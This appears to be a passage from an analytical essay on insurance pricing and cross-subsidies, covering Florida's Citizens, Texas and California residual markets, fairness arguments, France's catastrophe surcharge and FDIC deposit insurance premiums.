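Florida created Citizens Property Insurance Corporation in 2002 to cover homes that private companies refuse. The Florida Senate's *SB 634* (2025), a bill to amend state law, sets out the existing requirement that Citizens' rates be actuarially sound and not compete with those of private insurers. That requirement conflicts with a limit in the same law on how fast the rates can rise. Citizens' *2026 Rate Change* (2025) puts the limit for main homes at 15% a year from January 2026, after the last in a series of yearly one-point increases. For other homes, the limit is 50%.

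Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in early 2022 Citizens' homeowners rates needed to rise by more than 91% to cover expected costs. The cap on annual increases was 11% that year. Raising rates by the legal maximum every year from 2022 to 2026 would have increased them by 84% in total, still less than the increase needed in 2022.

A private insurer with the same costs would have had to charge almost twice as much as Citizens. Citizens, the insurer of last resort, had become the cheaper option, and it grew to 1.41 million policies by October 2023.

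By March 2026, Citizens Property Insurance Corporation had shrunk to 336,000 policies. Its *Citizens' 2026 Multiperil Rates to Drop Statewide* (2026) announced an average cut of 8.8% for its main type of homeowners policy and credited state laws that had reduced lawsuits over claims. Private companies had returned to the market, partly for the same reason. Capped increases had brought premiums closer to the estimated cost of the cover, but they could not have led to a rate cut only four years after a 91% shortfall, so the estimated cost must also have fallen a long way. A state cannot count on a similar fall when the cost comes from the weather.

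If a hurricane leaves Citizens, Florida's state-run property insurer, with a deficit, it can recover some of the money from people it doesn't insure. Its own customers pay first, through a surcharge of up to 15%. Citizens can then levy up to 10% a year on most property and car insurance policies in Florida until the deficit is covered. After the 2004 and 2005 hurricanes, Floridians paid such a levy until 2015. It never exceeded 1.4%, or $28 a year on a $2,000 policy, so few people had reason to question it.

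SB 634 would have lifted the cap for new Citizens policies but, like FEMA's rules, kept a cap for existing customers. The bill died in a Senate committee in March 2026. Rates were falling by then, so legislators had little reason to act.

### Texas and California

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association sells wind and hail cover along the Gulf Coast, where many private companies exclude those risks from their policies. Texas has no cap as simple as Florida's, but the state insurance commissioner can hold premiums down by refusing increases. In 2024 the association estimated that its residential rates were 38% below what they needed to be. Its board asked for a 10% increase, and the commissioner refused. After a bad storm, the association can levy insurers that sell property cover anywhere in Texas, so part of the cost can fall on companies whose customers live hundreds of miles inland.

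In California, every company that sells property insurance must belong to the FAIR Plan, which sells basic fire coverage to owners who cannot find it elsewhere. The state regulates private insurers' rates, and as wildfire losses rose, many companies stopped selling in dangerous areas rather than sell at a loss. The number of FAIR Plan policies more than doubled in four years. In January 2025, fires destroyed thousands of homes in the Los Angeles area, and the plan estimated its losses at about $4 billion. In February, the insurance commissioner approved a $1 billion levy on the plan's member companies, the first in more than thirty years. Under a rule the state had adopted the year before, insurers could ask to recover half of the levy from their customers through a temporary surcharge.

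Holding down private insurers' rates can therefore produce a cross-subsidy even when the public insurer's rates are fairly close to cost. Risky homes move into the public pool, and the levy spreads the pool's losses over everyone else.

### Who receives the Florida subsidy

Legislators usually defend low premiums as help for people who could not otherwise afford cover. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2015) tested this claim in *Under the Weather* with data from Citizens and found that the largest cross-subsidies went to the homeowners who needed them least. By some of their estimates, a household with 1% more wealth received over 1% more subsidy.

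Part of this is expected, because expensive houses cost more to insure and the same percentage discount is worth more on a larger premium. That alone would make the subsidy grow about as fast as the premium. An estimate above 1% suggests that richer households also get larger percentage discounts, which would fit the geography, since houses near the beach are both expensive and exposed.

Ben-Shahar and Logue became suspicious of the federal subsidies because they apply to flood damage from hurricanes but not to wind damage from tornadoes, although the two kinds of storm destroy similar amounts of property. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, they note that hurricane victims tend to live near the water, where property is expensive. In *The Perverse Effects of Subsidized Weather Insurance* (2016), they add that the subsidies encourage people to build and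 rebuild in places that storms hit often.

The finding comes from one state's insurer and from data more than ten years old. Only some of the estimates exceed 1%. Wealth can also be a misleading measure of need, because a retired couple may own a valuable house near the coast and have little income. Still, according to GAO, the old flood rates undercharged the most expensive houses, which also fits poorly with the idea that low premiums mainly help the poor.

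### The case for low premiums

Some owners cannot afford the full rate. GAO estimates that the median full-risk flood premium will take at least 2% of household income in ten states. The figure is 3.1% for Black policyholders and 2.5% for white policyholders, because Black policyholders have lower incomes. These estimates are rough because GAO had to assume that each policyholder earned the neighborhood's median income.

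Higher premiums also drive people out of the program, and the government may end up paying for their losses through disaster aid. The senators who want to halt Risk Rating 2.0 argue that it will therefore cost taxpayers more in the long run. The program had about 5.1 million policies in January 2019 and was losing around 5,000 a month before the new method began. In the fourteen months after it began, the program lost 12,500 a month. It now has close to 4.5 million policies, so the loss has apparently slowed to about 6,000 a month, if the counts are comparable. The new rates probably pushed people out, but these figures do not show a collapsing pool.

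The research paper *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World* makes a stronger version of this argument. It accepts that subsidized cover led to too much building in flood-prone areas, but finds that risk-based premiums have two unintended drawbacks. They increase disaster aid to people who drop their cover, and they expose owners to reclassification risk, the chance that new information about a house will permanently raise its premium. No private company sells insurance against that risk. An owner who bought a house in 1995, when FEMA rated it as safe, cannot undo the purchase after a model rates it as dangerous. A cap on yearly premium increases gives that owner some protection, much as insurance would.

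This justifies a cap for people who already own their homes. It does little for someone buying today, who can learn the premium first and offer less for the house. On this reasoning, FEMA's rule letting a buyer take over the seller's discount is hard to defend, although it helped make the reform acceptable.

### Full prices with vouchers

Kunreuther and Pauly propose a different way to protect poorer owners. Each owner's premium would reflect their own risk. If it exceeded a set share of the owner's income or housing costs, the government would provide a voucher or tax credit for part of it. Owners could also take out a long-term loan, tied to the property, to raise the house or move its wiring and boiler to a higher floor. If the work lowered the premium by more than the loan payments, the owner would save money immediately.

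A premium cap delays the financial reward for making a house safer. On the policy with a full rate of $2,200, the owner pays $1,200. Suppose raising the house would cut the full rate to $800, and the loan would cost $1,000 a year. An owner paying the full rate would save $1,400 a year in premiums and come out $400 ahead. Under the cap, the owner would save only $400 in the first year and be $600 worse off. The capped premium keeps rising, however, and by the fourth year the saving exceeds the cost of the loan, even if the full rate stays the same. An owner who plans to move within three years therefore has no financial reason to raise the house unless the buyer will pay for it.

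GAO estimated the cost of this kind of help. In one version, the government would pay any part of the premium above 1% of income, so a household that earns $40,000 and owes $900 would pay $400 and the government $500. This would cost between $585 million and $2.0 billion in its first year, depending on the limits. Another version, with discounts of 40% to 80% that grow as income falls, would cost about $1.3 billion. The discounted premiums cost about $3.9 billion in 2023, including the selling companies' share.

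The comparison somewhat favors vouchers. GAO counted only current policyholders in single-family primary residences, and an attractive voucher would bring in new customers. Capped discounts also shrink every year, while vouchers would continue. GAO projects that the discounts will cost less than $1.3 billion a year from about 2034. The main advantage of vouchers is that they would be awarded based on income, not on how far a person's old premium fell below their risk.

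Vouchers would also put the cost in the federal budget. GAO considers this visibility an advantage, but it gives legislators a reason to prefer the cap. Like the regulated fares Posner described, the cap needs no appropriation. In May 2022 the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, asked Congress for means-tested discounts for households earning up to 120% of the local median income. Congress has instead kept extending the program for a few weeks or months at a time, and in March 2026 testimony GAO reported that the law still requires FEMA to charge premiums too low to cover the full risk.

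## Fairness claims: paying for one's own risk or sharing it

Many owners of old houses thought full flood premiums were unfair because they had bought before anyone mapped the risk. Supporters of full premiums could answer with a different principle, that it was unfair to charge other people for the flood risk of a house by the sea.

Actuarial fairness is the principle that each customer should pay the expected cost of their own risk. The owners of the two plants with expected losses of $10 million and $30 million a year would therefore pay those amounts. Solidarity is the principle that members of a pool should share costs regardless of their individual risk. Each owner could pay a flat $20 million, or charges could rise with income, as in tax-funded health systems.

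### Each for their own risk

In gambling, a bet is fair if neither side gains from it on average. The economist Kenneth Arrow used the word in this arithmetic sense, with no moral content, in "Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care" (1963), where a policy is actuarially fair if its premium equals the average claim. Anyone who dislikes uncertainty is better off buying insurance at that price.

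The moral argument adds several premises:

- Each customer brings the pool a cost that the insurer can estimate in advance.
- People should pay the costs they bring, unless others agree to share them.
- If a high-risk customer pays less, someone who did not create the risk and did not agree to share it has to pay more.

It follows that a flat price wrongs the safe customer, even if nobody behaves any worse because of it.

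The premise that people should pay for the costs they bring is weak when they did not cause those costs. A person with an inherited disease, for example, brings a high cost to a health insurer without having done anything to cause it. During the AIDS epidemic, many insurers claimed that covering people at high risk of HIV infection was unfair to healthier customers. The philosopher Norman Daniels (1990) answered that insurers were wrong to treat actuarial fairness as an obvious requirement of social fairness. Healthy people's low risk is often luck too, so their claim to the savings needs further argument. The premise is much stronger when customers control the risk, as the riskier plant's owner does by declining to spend $8 million on safety.

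### An egalitarian case for unequal prices

Another defense of risk-based prices appeals to equality. It compares what customers gain from a policy, while most arguments compare what they pay.

In this example, two people have medical bills that average $5,000 and $3,500 a year. Each dislikes uncertainty enough to pay up to 25% more than that average for full cover, or $6,250 and $4,375. An insurer whose only cost is paying these bills breaks even at either set of prices in the table. Each customer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

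| | Sicker customer pays | Sicker customer gains | Healthier customer pays | Healthier customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat price | $4,250 | $2,000 | $4,250 | $125 |
| Risk-based price | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,500 | $875 |

The two customers gain $2,125 in total under either price, but the flat price gives 94% of it to the sicker one. Insurance works only if several people join, so neither customer has a better claim to the gain. If an even split is fairest, the risk-based price comes closer to it.

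This counts only the gains from the policy. The sicker customer starts $1,500 a year behind through no fault of their own, and only the flat price closes that gap. A defender of risk-based pricing can reply that taxes should close it, because then everyone helps, not only the insurer's healthy customers. But if the legislature will not vote for the tax, the flat premium may be the only help available.

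The result also depends on riskier people being willing and able to pay more. Suppose the sicker customer has only $4,500 to spend. This person can't buy insurance at $5,000 and gains nothing, while the healthier one still gains $875. At the flat price, the sicker customer gains $250 and the healthier one gains $125, so the gains are now more equal under flat pricing.

### The case for sharing

"The Struggle for the Soul of Health Insurance" (1993), by the political scientist Deborah Stone, is the best-known statement of the solidarity case. According to the summary in Jost's *A Mutual Aid Society?* (2012), Stone contrasted mutual aid, "the essence of community" in the face of sickness, with the rule that each person should pay for their own risk. She argued that sorting customers into ever smaller groups eventually destroys mutual aid. Stone (2008) later called it perverse that American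 health insurers try hard to avoid sick people.

She argues from the purpose of insurance, which is to pool losses. An insurer that knew everyone's future medical bills would charge each customer that amount, and nobody would be insured. Supporters of actuarial pricing can accept that insurance should pool losses. Two owners whose houses each have a 1% chance of flooding share the cost under either principle, because the lucky owner pays for the unlucky one. Solidarity also moves money between people whose risks already differ, which the purpose of insurance alone cannot justify.

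Another premise is that risk classes are partly conventions. Suppose drivers aged 24 cost an insurer $1,400 a year on average and rural drivers cost $600. Both averages are accurate, but a rural driver aged 24 belongs to both groups, so it is unclear which one measures this driver's "own" risk. The insurer can look at young rural drivers separately, but there is always another trait to add, and each smaller group provides less evidence. Still, insurers can check which groupings predict losses better. The convention argument is therefore a good reason to distrust weak rating factors, but it has little force against charging more for a 35-year-old single-walled fuel tank.

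The moral case for sharing risk rests mostly on the premise that much risk is unchosen. Arrow's article gives a version of this case that doesn't depend on generosity. He noted that nonprofit health plans such as Blue Cross tended to charge everyone the same, which moved money from healthy people to sick ones, and that competition would break up such plans. But he added that the transfer is partly insurance over a longer period, since it protects healthy people against becoming bad risks later. Homeowners face this reclassification risk when a new flood model raises their premiums.

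In "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources" (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what insurance people would buy against disability if they did not know their own chances of it. Everyone would then be an equal risk, so a flat premium would also be actuarially fair. Paying for one's own risk and sharing it therefore conflict only once people know something about their own risk.

But a rule that insurers must ignore whatever customers did not choose has odd effects. Suppose one family inherits a $200,000 house near a forest, with a 1% yearly chance of burning down, and another inherits a $1 million house in a protected suburb, with a 0.2% chance. Neither family chose the location or the value, and each house has an expected loss of $2,000 a year. The table shows what an insurer that needs $4,000 from the two families would charge each under different rules.

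| Premium depends on | House near the forest | House in the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Place and value | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Value only | $667 | $3,333 |
| Place only | $3,333 | $667 |
| Neither | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Ignoring both unchosen facts brings the families back to where they started. Ignoring only the value makes the poorer family pay five times as much as the richer one. So a solidarity rule that aims to help the unlucky has to ban the factors that hurt people who are already worse off, rather than all unchosen factors.

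### American opinion

Dixon and Anderson (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults for RAND, a research organization, on how insurers should price health, term life, car and flood cover. Bell (2024) puts the sample at 867 people, so each percentage has a margin of error of at least three points. The table combines the shares that Bell and Claims Journal (2024) reported.

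| Reason for charging more | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Flood: the home is at higher risk | About two thirds |
| Flood: the home is at higher risk, but the owner has a low income and few assets | Under 40% |
| Health: heavy drinking, smoking or illegal drugs | About 60% or more |
| Health: obesity | About 45% |
| Health: gender, age, race, past illness, genetic traits or exposure to pollution | Under 30% |
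| Health: certain genetic disorders | 6% |

Answers about life insurance were similar to those about health insurance. Dixon and Anderson conclude that people accept a rating factor more readily when the customer controls it and when it bears directly on the insured risk. This fits car insurance findings from the Insurance Research Council, an industry research group. According to Business Wire, 85% of its respondents thought it fair to base prices on traffic violations, and 76% thought it fair to base them on past claims.

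Adding the owner's income to the flood question also cut support by more than a quarter, although income has nothing to do with the chance of a flood. Respondents seem to have been judging who could afford to pay. *Reasonable and Risk-Based?* (Miller, Dixon and Clancy 2019) considers means-tested flood discounts, which reflect the same concern.

About two thirds of respondents to the flood questions wanted owners of riskier homes to pay more, yet over half preferred a plan in which owners in low-risk areas pay an extra $500 or $1,000 to lower premiums in high-risk areas. These answers are consistent if people want premiums to rise with risk, but by less than expected losses do. Peltzman's vote-seeking politician would choose the same partial cross-subsidy. Such pricing is therefore not evidence of lobbying by itself, because voters may want it.

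When told that sea-level rise was the cause of higher premiums, nearly 70% of respondents said that either the federal government should cover the increase or low-risk owners should pay 100% to 300% more. That figure combines people who would share the cost among property owners with people who would have the federal government pay it. Respondents also didn't have to pay anything themselves, and members of Congress learned in 2014 how much opinions can change once people do.

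Men, older people, white respondents and people in richer households were more in favor of linking premiums to risk. U.S. law still allows health insurers to charge by age, although fewer than 30% of respondents supported this.

### France's uniform surcharge

France bases its disaster insurance on solidarity. Under a scheme created in 1982, ordinary property policies must cover floods and, in the overseas territories, cyclones, once the government declares a natural disaster. The scheme has also covered drought-related ground movement since 1989. Customers pay a surcharge that the state sets at the same rate nationwide, currently 20% of the premium on homes and business property.

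In *L'assurance des catastrophes naturelles* (2026), the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, distinguishes two principles in the scheme: insurance, in which people with equal exposure pay for one another's losses, and solidarity, in which cover is compulsory and the rate ignores exposure. The surcharge averages about €40 a year per household, which implies an underlying premium of about €200. A house on a hill and a house beside a river with that premium both pay €40. The Caisse centrale de réassurance (CCR), the public reinsurer that supports the scheme, estimates that cover in the French Antilles would cost ten times as much without the scheme. Larger and more valuable homes usually have higher underlying premiums, so the surcharge comes close to the "value only" rule in the table above.

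A private insurer has reason to drop a house by the river, because it brings in no more surcharge than a house on a hill. The state discourages this in several ways. CCR, a reinsurer backed by an unlimited state guarantee, covers half of an insurer's disaster losses and everything above a threshold. A public pricing bureau can also order an insurer to accept a customer it has refused. So far few insurers have left. Batiweb's *Sinistres* (2026) reports that homeowners had a normal choice of insurers in 97.7% of mainland communes, though choice is more limited overseas.

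The scheme's financial trouble came more from the level of the surcharge than from its flatness. The rate stayed at 12% from 2001 until the end of 2024, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament. Drought damage rose to €1.35 billion a year over the latest five years, against an average of €700 million since 1989. By 2023 CCR had used up its disaster reserves. The government raised the rate to 20% in January 2025, which added about €15 a year to the average household's bill. Boursorama's *La Caisse centrale de réassurance triple son bénéfice en 2025* (2026) reports that the increase brought CCR another €541 million that year. Unlike some Americans in 2013, no owner got a quote in the thousands. A uniform price makes it easy to raise money, because each person's share of an increase is small.

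The surcharge does little for prevention, though. The owner by the river who moves the electrical system upstairs still pays the same €40. France has tried to make up for this with grants from the Barnier fund for work that protects buildings. Lawmakers complained in 2024 that the fund would get €300 million the next year, instead of the €450 million that its traditional share of the surcharge would have provided. Senator Christine Lavarde told AFP that this was "almost like an unnamed tax" (Boursorama, *Catastrophes naturelles*, 2024).

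Some deputies wanted premiums to reflect risk more closely. In April 2026, the lower house passed a version of a reform bill that allowed higher surcharges on second homes and on business property worth more than €20 million. La Gazette France's *Meuse* (2026) explains that these would apply in exposed areas. Opponents argued that the clause threatened the "universality" of access to insurance. They had the government's support but failed to delete it, according to Batiweb's *Catastrophes naturelles* (2026). The clause covered the owners with the weakest claim to solidarity, since few people need a second home in an exposed area.

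Parliament passed the final law on December 4, 2026. *Catastrophes naturelles* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama, describes a power to set different rates for businesses and households but does not mention the exposed areas. The junior minister for ecology, Mathieu Lefèvre, defended this power by saying that businesses pay in twice as much as they get back. La France insoumise, a left-wing party, voted against the law because it expected households to make up any cut for businesses. Both arguments are about fairness between businesses and households, not about charging individual owners for their own exposure.

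The law lets insurers offer more than it costs to restore a damaged house to its previous state, and the owner must spend the extra on protection against future disasters. The French Treasury puts the average added cost at 20%. According to MySweetImmo's *Catastrophes naturelles* (2026), an owner who refuses the offer risks a higher deductible on later claims. This penalizes a choice while keeping location out of the price, which is close to the distinction RAND's respondents made. But the incentive begins only after a first disaster.

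### When the customer is a company

Much of the solidarity case doesn't apply when the customers are companies, because they take on their risks by choice. A company that owns a reactor decides what to build, where to build it and how much to spend on maintenance, and it keeps the profits. A buyer of an old and dangerous plant can usually inspect it first and pay less for it.

The owners can also bear bad luck more easily than a household can, because investors can hold shares in many companies. If the plants' risks stay the same, someone who owns 1% of each of the two plants pays $400,000 a year in premiums under either a flat or a risk-based price, so the cross-subsidy doesn't change that investor's total. But under a risk-based price, the riskier plant makes its $8 million improvement. Total premiums fall to $20 million, and the investor's share of premiums and safety spending together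 falls to $280,000, so the flat price leaves diversified owners worse off even though it is supposed to protect them.

This reasoning fails for a family whose savings are all in one gas station. Michigan's small tank owners had more in common with the homeowners described in the previous section than with shareholders in a utility, and the state still gives them a lower deductible. Workers and the surrounding town also lose if a high premium closes a plant. They have a claim to assistance, but subsidizing the plant's insurance is an indirect way to provide it, since much of the money may go to the owners.

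The egalitarian argument for risk-based prices doesn't easily carry over to companies either. It depends on riskier customers valuing cover more, and a poorly funded company may value it less. Suppose the riskier plant belongs to a company worth only $200 million. A $1 billion accident would bankrupt it, so its owners would lose $200 million and the victims would bear the rest. If the chance of an accident is 3% a year, the owners' expected loss is $6 million a year. They would never willingly pay the risk-based price of $30 million, because most of the policy's benefit would go to the victims.

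The simplest premise of actuarial fairness, that people should pay for the costs they cause, still applies here almost literally, because the company's activity creates the danger and strangers would suffer the damage. Fairness to those strangers is a good reason to make cover compulsory, but it is no reason to make the price flat.

### Fairness claims that companies make

Companies rarely ask for solidarity by name. They are more likely to ask for equal treatment, arguing that firms with the same license should pay the same charge. This argument doesn't establish that a flat premium is fairer, because a risk-based premium also treats firms equally by charging them the same price per dollar of expected loss.

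A narrower version of the claim is much stronger. A regulator should not charge one firm more than another without evidence that the first is more dangerous. Ten accident-free years reveal little about which of the two plants is more dangerous, so a surcharge based on the accident record alone would be close to arbitrary. The firms can fairly demand a published method and a right of appeal. But once inspections or engineering data show that one plant is more dangerous, the claim no longer supports equal prices.

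Small firms often say that a charge is unfair because they can least afford it. Sometimes they are right on actuarial grounds. If a small plant that could do at most $100 million of damage also had to pay a flat $20 million a year, its annual premium would be 20% of its worst possible loss. A charge based on the size of the possible damage would fix this without a cross-subsidy. Small banks make a related complaint when they say that larger rivals have a government guarantee they don't pay for. Charging a small firm less than its expected loss is different, because its competitors have to make up the shortfall. A government may have good reasons to keep small firms in a market, but it could subsidize them openly, and it would then have to say how much the policy costs.

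New entrants to an insurance pool have a good objection to paying for old losses, as first-time buyers of American flood insurance must. The principle of paying for one's own risk does not support the charge, because old losses are not part of the entrant's expected cost. Nor does the principle of sharing risk, because the entrant was not in the pool when the others shared it. By the same reasoning, earlier members can fairly ask for an entry fee when a company joins a pool with large reserves, since it gets protection that they paid for.

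## Regulators' reluctance to reveal which firms are dangerous

Even when fairness gives no reason to charge dangerous and safe firms the same, a regulator may prefer a flat price because a higher premium can make a dangerous firm more likely to fail. If depositors learn that a bank's premium has tripled, those with deposits above the insurance limit have a reason to withdraw them, and a bank that loses enough deposits fails. The higher premium also takes money from the bank when it can least afford it.

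US deposit insurance is a good place to study the problem because it charged a single rate for almost sixty years and has charged by risk for more than thirty.

### One rate for every bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collected the flat rate that Congress set in 1935, about 8.3 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of deposits. A bank with $500 million of deposits therefore owed about $417,000 a year. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020), a study by the agency's staff, describes how rebates reduced what banks actually paid after 1950.

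Bank failures multiplied in the 1980s, and the rebates stopped. According to the FDIC, the rate rose to 12 basis points in 1990, at least 15 in 1991 and 23 in 1993. At the 1993 rate, the same $500 million bank owed $1.15 million. The small subsidy its owners had paid to riskier banks for decades had become a large one.

This may help explain why Congress ordered risk-based premiums in 1991, after small banks had defended the flat rate for so long. Such premiums were already under discussion in July 1985, when an *American Banker* headline described them as "under fire" at a Senate hearing. In 1989 Congress told the FDIC to study them, and in December 1990 the agency recommended them, partly to reduce the cross-subsidy and partly to discourage risk-taking. Congress was also reacting to bank failures, so it is hard to say how much the premiums safe banks paid influenced its decision.

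### The matrix of 1993

From January 1993 the FDIC set each bank's insurance rate using two measures. One was capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to. The other was the rating that government examiners give each bank, from 1 (best) to 5. This rating is called CAMELS, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the last of which was added in 1996. The FDIC divided banks into three groups on each measure and assigned a rate to each of the nine combinations.

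The table shows four of the boxes. The failure rates come from Garnett and colleagues and cover 1985 to 2000, so the rates for the early years are based on the boxes banks would have fallen into. The expected loss is a rough estimate that assumes a failure costs the fund 15% of the bank's deposits. The last four columns are in basis points.

| Bank | Failed within five years | Expected loss per year | Rate 1993–95 | Rate 1996–2006 | Rate 2007–08 |
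|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, rating 1 or 2 | 0.77% | 2 | 23 | 0 | 5–7 |
| Well capitalized, rating 3 | 2.67% | 8 | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| Adequately capitalized, rating 4 or 5 | 14.43% | 46 | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Undercapitalized, rating 4 or 5 | 28.84% | 99 | 31 | 27 | 43 |

In 1993 the weakest banks paid about a third more for deposit insurance than the safest, although they failed 37 times as often. The FDIC kept the range narrow for two reasons. It had to rebuild its empty insurance fund, and since most banks were in the safest category, most of the money had to come from them. It also feared that high premiums would make weak banks fail.

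The fear that higher premiums would further weaken struggling banks was reasonable. An undercapitalized bank with $500 million of deposits and $15 million of capital would owe $1.55 million a year at 31 basis points and $4.95 million at 99. The difference would use up more than a fifth of its current capital every year. But this concern is about the cost of the premium, and it would apply even if the premium were kept secret.

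Banks mostly liked the arrangement, and most of the comment letters favored keeping the nine boxes and treating large and small banks alike. The FDIC also asked whether to add a box with lower premiums for the very safest banks, and most of the 108 letters on that question were in favor. The writers disagreed about who should qualify, and the FDIC dropped the idea because every other bank would have had to pay more.

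### Ten years at zero

By 1996 the fund had reached its legal target of 1.25% of insured deposits. Congress then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at that level. For the next ten years about 95% of banks paid nothing. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks with $262 billion of deposits had never paid a premium. Brokerage firms such as Merrill Lynch were moving customers' cash into insured banks without paying premiums on those deposits.

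The price went flat again for most banks because the fund was full and healthy banks saw no reason to keep paying. These reasons were unrelated to protecting weak banks. The change also made the remaining premiums more revealing, because paying one now identified a bank as one of the weakest 5%.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which became law in February 2006, let the FDIC charge every bank premiums again. Established banks that had helped rebuild the fund received one-time credits totaling about $4.7 billion, which reduced the premiums they owed. New banks paid the highest rate in the safest category for their first five years.

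The FDIC still undercharged the weakest banks and acknowledged doing so. Between 2007 and 2012, 60.6% of banks in the worst category failed within five years. Under the same rough assumption as in the table, their expected loss was about 255 basis points a year, but the base rate was 43 to 45 basis points.

### Charging before the losses arrive

A regulator can avoid some of this problem by charging a risky bank more while it is still strong. A bank that lends heavily to property developers in a boom can afford a higher premium then, and its depositors are unlikely to take the increase as a sign that the bank is about to fail.

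The FDIC tried this in 2011 for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, replacing their risk categories with a scorecard that estimates how a bank would fare in a crisis up to three years away. The performance score is based 30% on examiners' ratings, 50% on the bank's ability to withstand losses on loans and other assets, and 20% on its ability to withstand a loss of funding. A separate score estimates how much the fund would lose if the bank failed.

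The scorecard's measures, calculated from 2006 data, would have predicted the FDIC's 2009 ranking of large banks more than twice as well as the old measures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the FDIC had picked the measures for how well they matched the ranking, which rested largely on its own judgment since few large banks had failed.

The FDIC had hundreds of failures of smaller banks to learn from, and in 2016 it began pricing these banks' insurance with a statistical model of the chance of failure within three years. Garnett and colleagues compare the new and old methods by an accuracy ratio, which is 1 if a method ranks every bank that later failed as riskier than every bank that survived, and 0 if it does no better than chance. For 2006 the new method scored 0.70 and the old one 0.35. For 2009, when the weak banks were already easy to spot, both scored above 0.90. The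 FDIC built the model on data that included those failures, so the new method's advantage may be smaller in the next crisis.

Large and small banks also had opposite interests in a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which made the FDIC charge banks on nearly all their liabilities, not only their domestic deposits. Before the change, banks with more than $10 billion of assets held 80% of the industry's assets but paid 70% of the premiums. Afterward they paid about 80%, and Senators Hutchison and Tester said openly that raising the large banks' share was the aim.

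### One bank's bill

A bank with $2 billion of assets and $200 million of equity pays deposit insurance premiums on the difference, $1.8 billion, so each basis point in its rate costs it $180,000 a year. The FDIC calculates that rate from eight measures, including the bank's capital, profits, bad loans and growth. Another is a weighted average of the six CAMELS components, with capital and management weighted at 25% each, asset quality at 20% and the other three at 10% each.

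Suppose examiners have rated the bank 2 overall and the formula gives 8 basis points, so it pays $1.44 million. The examiners then find bad loans and careless management and lower the overall rating to 4. The average of the component ratings rises from 2.0 to 3.6, which adds only about 2.4 basis points through the formula. But the FDIC also limits rates by overall rating. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022) raised the whole schedule by 2 basis points from 2023, so a small established bank rated 4 or 5 now starts at no less than 18 basis points. The bank's bill therefore rises to $3.24 million. If it earns $20 million a year before tax, the downgrade costs it 9% of its profit, which gives it a real incentive to fix the loans.

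A bank that examiners rate 1 or 2 has a starting rate of at most 18 basis points, so anyone who saw a higher starting rate would know that the examiners were worried.

### After the 2023 failures

Supervisors had rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until 2022. On March 9, 2023, a day after it announced losses and a plan to raise capital, depositors withdrew $42 billion. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The scorecard would have given little warning of this risk, because it counts checking and savings deposits as stable funding even when they exceed the limit.

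The government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost from the industry. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) set a charge of 3.36 basis points a quarter on the uninsured deposits that each bank held at the end of 2022, to collect $16.3 billion in total. The first $5 billion was exempt, so small banks owed nothing, and a bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits owed $33.6 million a quarter.

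This charge was based on how much a bank benefited from the rescue, which had protected depositors above the insurance limit. A safe bank and a shaky one with the same amount of uninsured deposits paid the same. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called the rule flawed in several respects. By September 2025 the FDIC expected to collect $16.9 billion to cover losses of $16.7 billion, so in December it cut the eighth quarterly rate to 2.97 basis points and promised to credit banks for any remaining excess. Kleinpaste (2026), writing for the American Bankers Association, welcomed the cut.

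With the fund full again, premiums are under downward pressure, as they were in 1996. In June 2026 the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) proposed lowering rates by 2 basis points for small banks and 1 for large ones. The proposal would also raise the threshold for large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion. Large banks could earn a further cut of up to 1 basis point by preparing data that would help the FDIC sell them if they failed. The FDIC estimates that 76 banks would change category and that the industry would pay $4 billion less (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

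The community banks' association had asked for the cut in small banks' premiums, according to ICBA's *FDIC proposes reducing DIF assessments for community banks* (2026). The bankers' association is questioning the FDIC's long-run goal for the fund, 2% of insured deposits. Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026), in *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?*, argue that the agency based this goal on estimates made during the crisis, which turned out to be well above the fund's actual losses from bank failures. The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* instead argued for keeping premiums up while banks are making record profits.

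The proposal would not flatten prices. The Kansas City Fed gives the current range for established community banks as 5 to 32 basis points, and a uniform cut of 2 points would make it 3 to 30. The safest banks would save 40% and the riskiest 6%. But a few more uniform cuts would bring the safest banks to zero, as in 1996, and the FDIC would again be unable to charge different prices within the largest group.

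### What banks may not disclose

Examiners' ratings of banks are confidential. The FDIC's 1992 rules made a bank's premium category confidential too, because anyone who knew the category could work out much of the rating. In 2005 the bank regulators found that companies selling liability insurance to bank directors were asking applicants for their ratings. The regulators reminded banks that sharing the ratings was illegal, so private insurers had to set premiums without the government's best information about the banks.

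According to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (June 2026)*, the FDIC has proposed loosening the rules, which would let banks share confidential supervisory information for business purposes with outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement.

Secrecy leaves most of the incentive in place. The owners of the $2 billion bank still lose $1.8 million a year after the downgrade, even if no one else knows why. But they avoid the further penalty that worried depositors and lenders would impose, which could be much larger than the premium.

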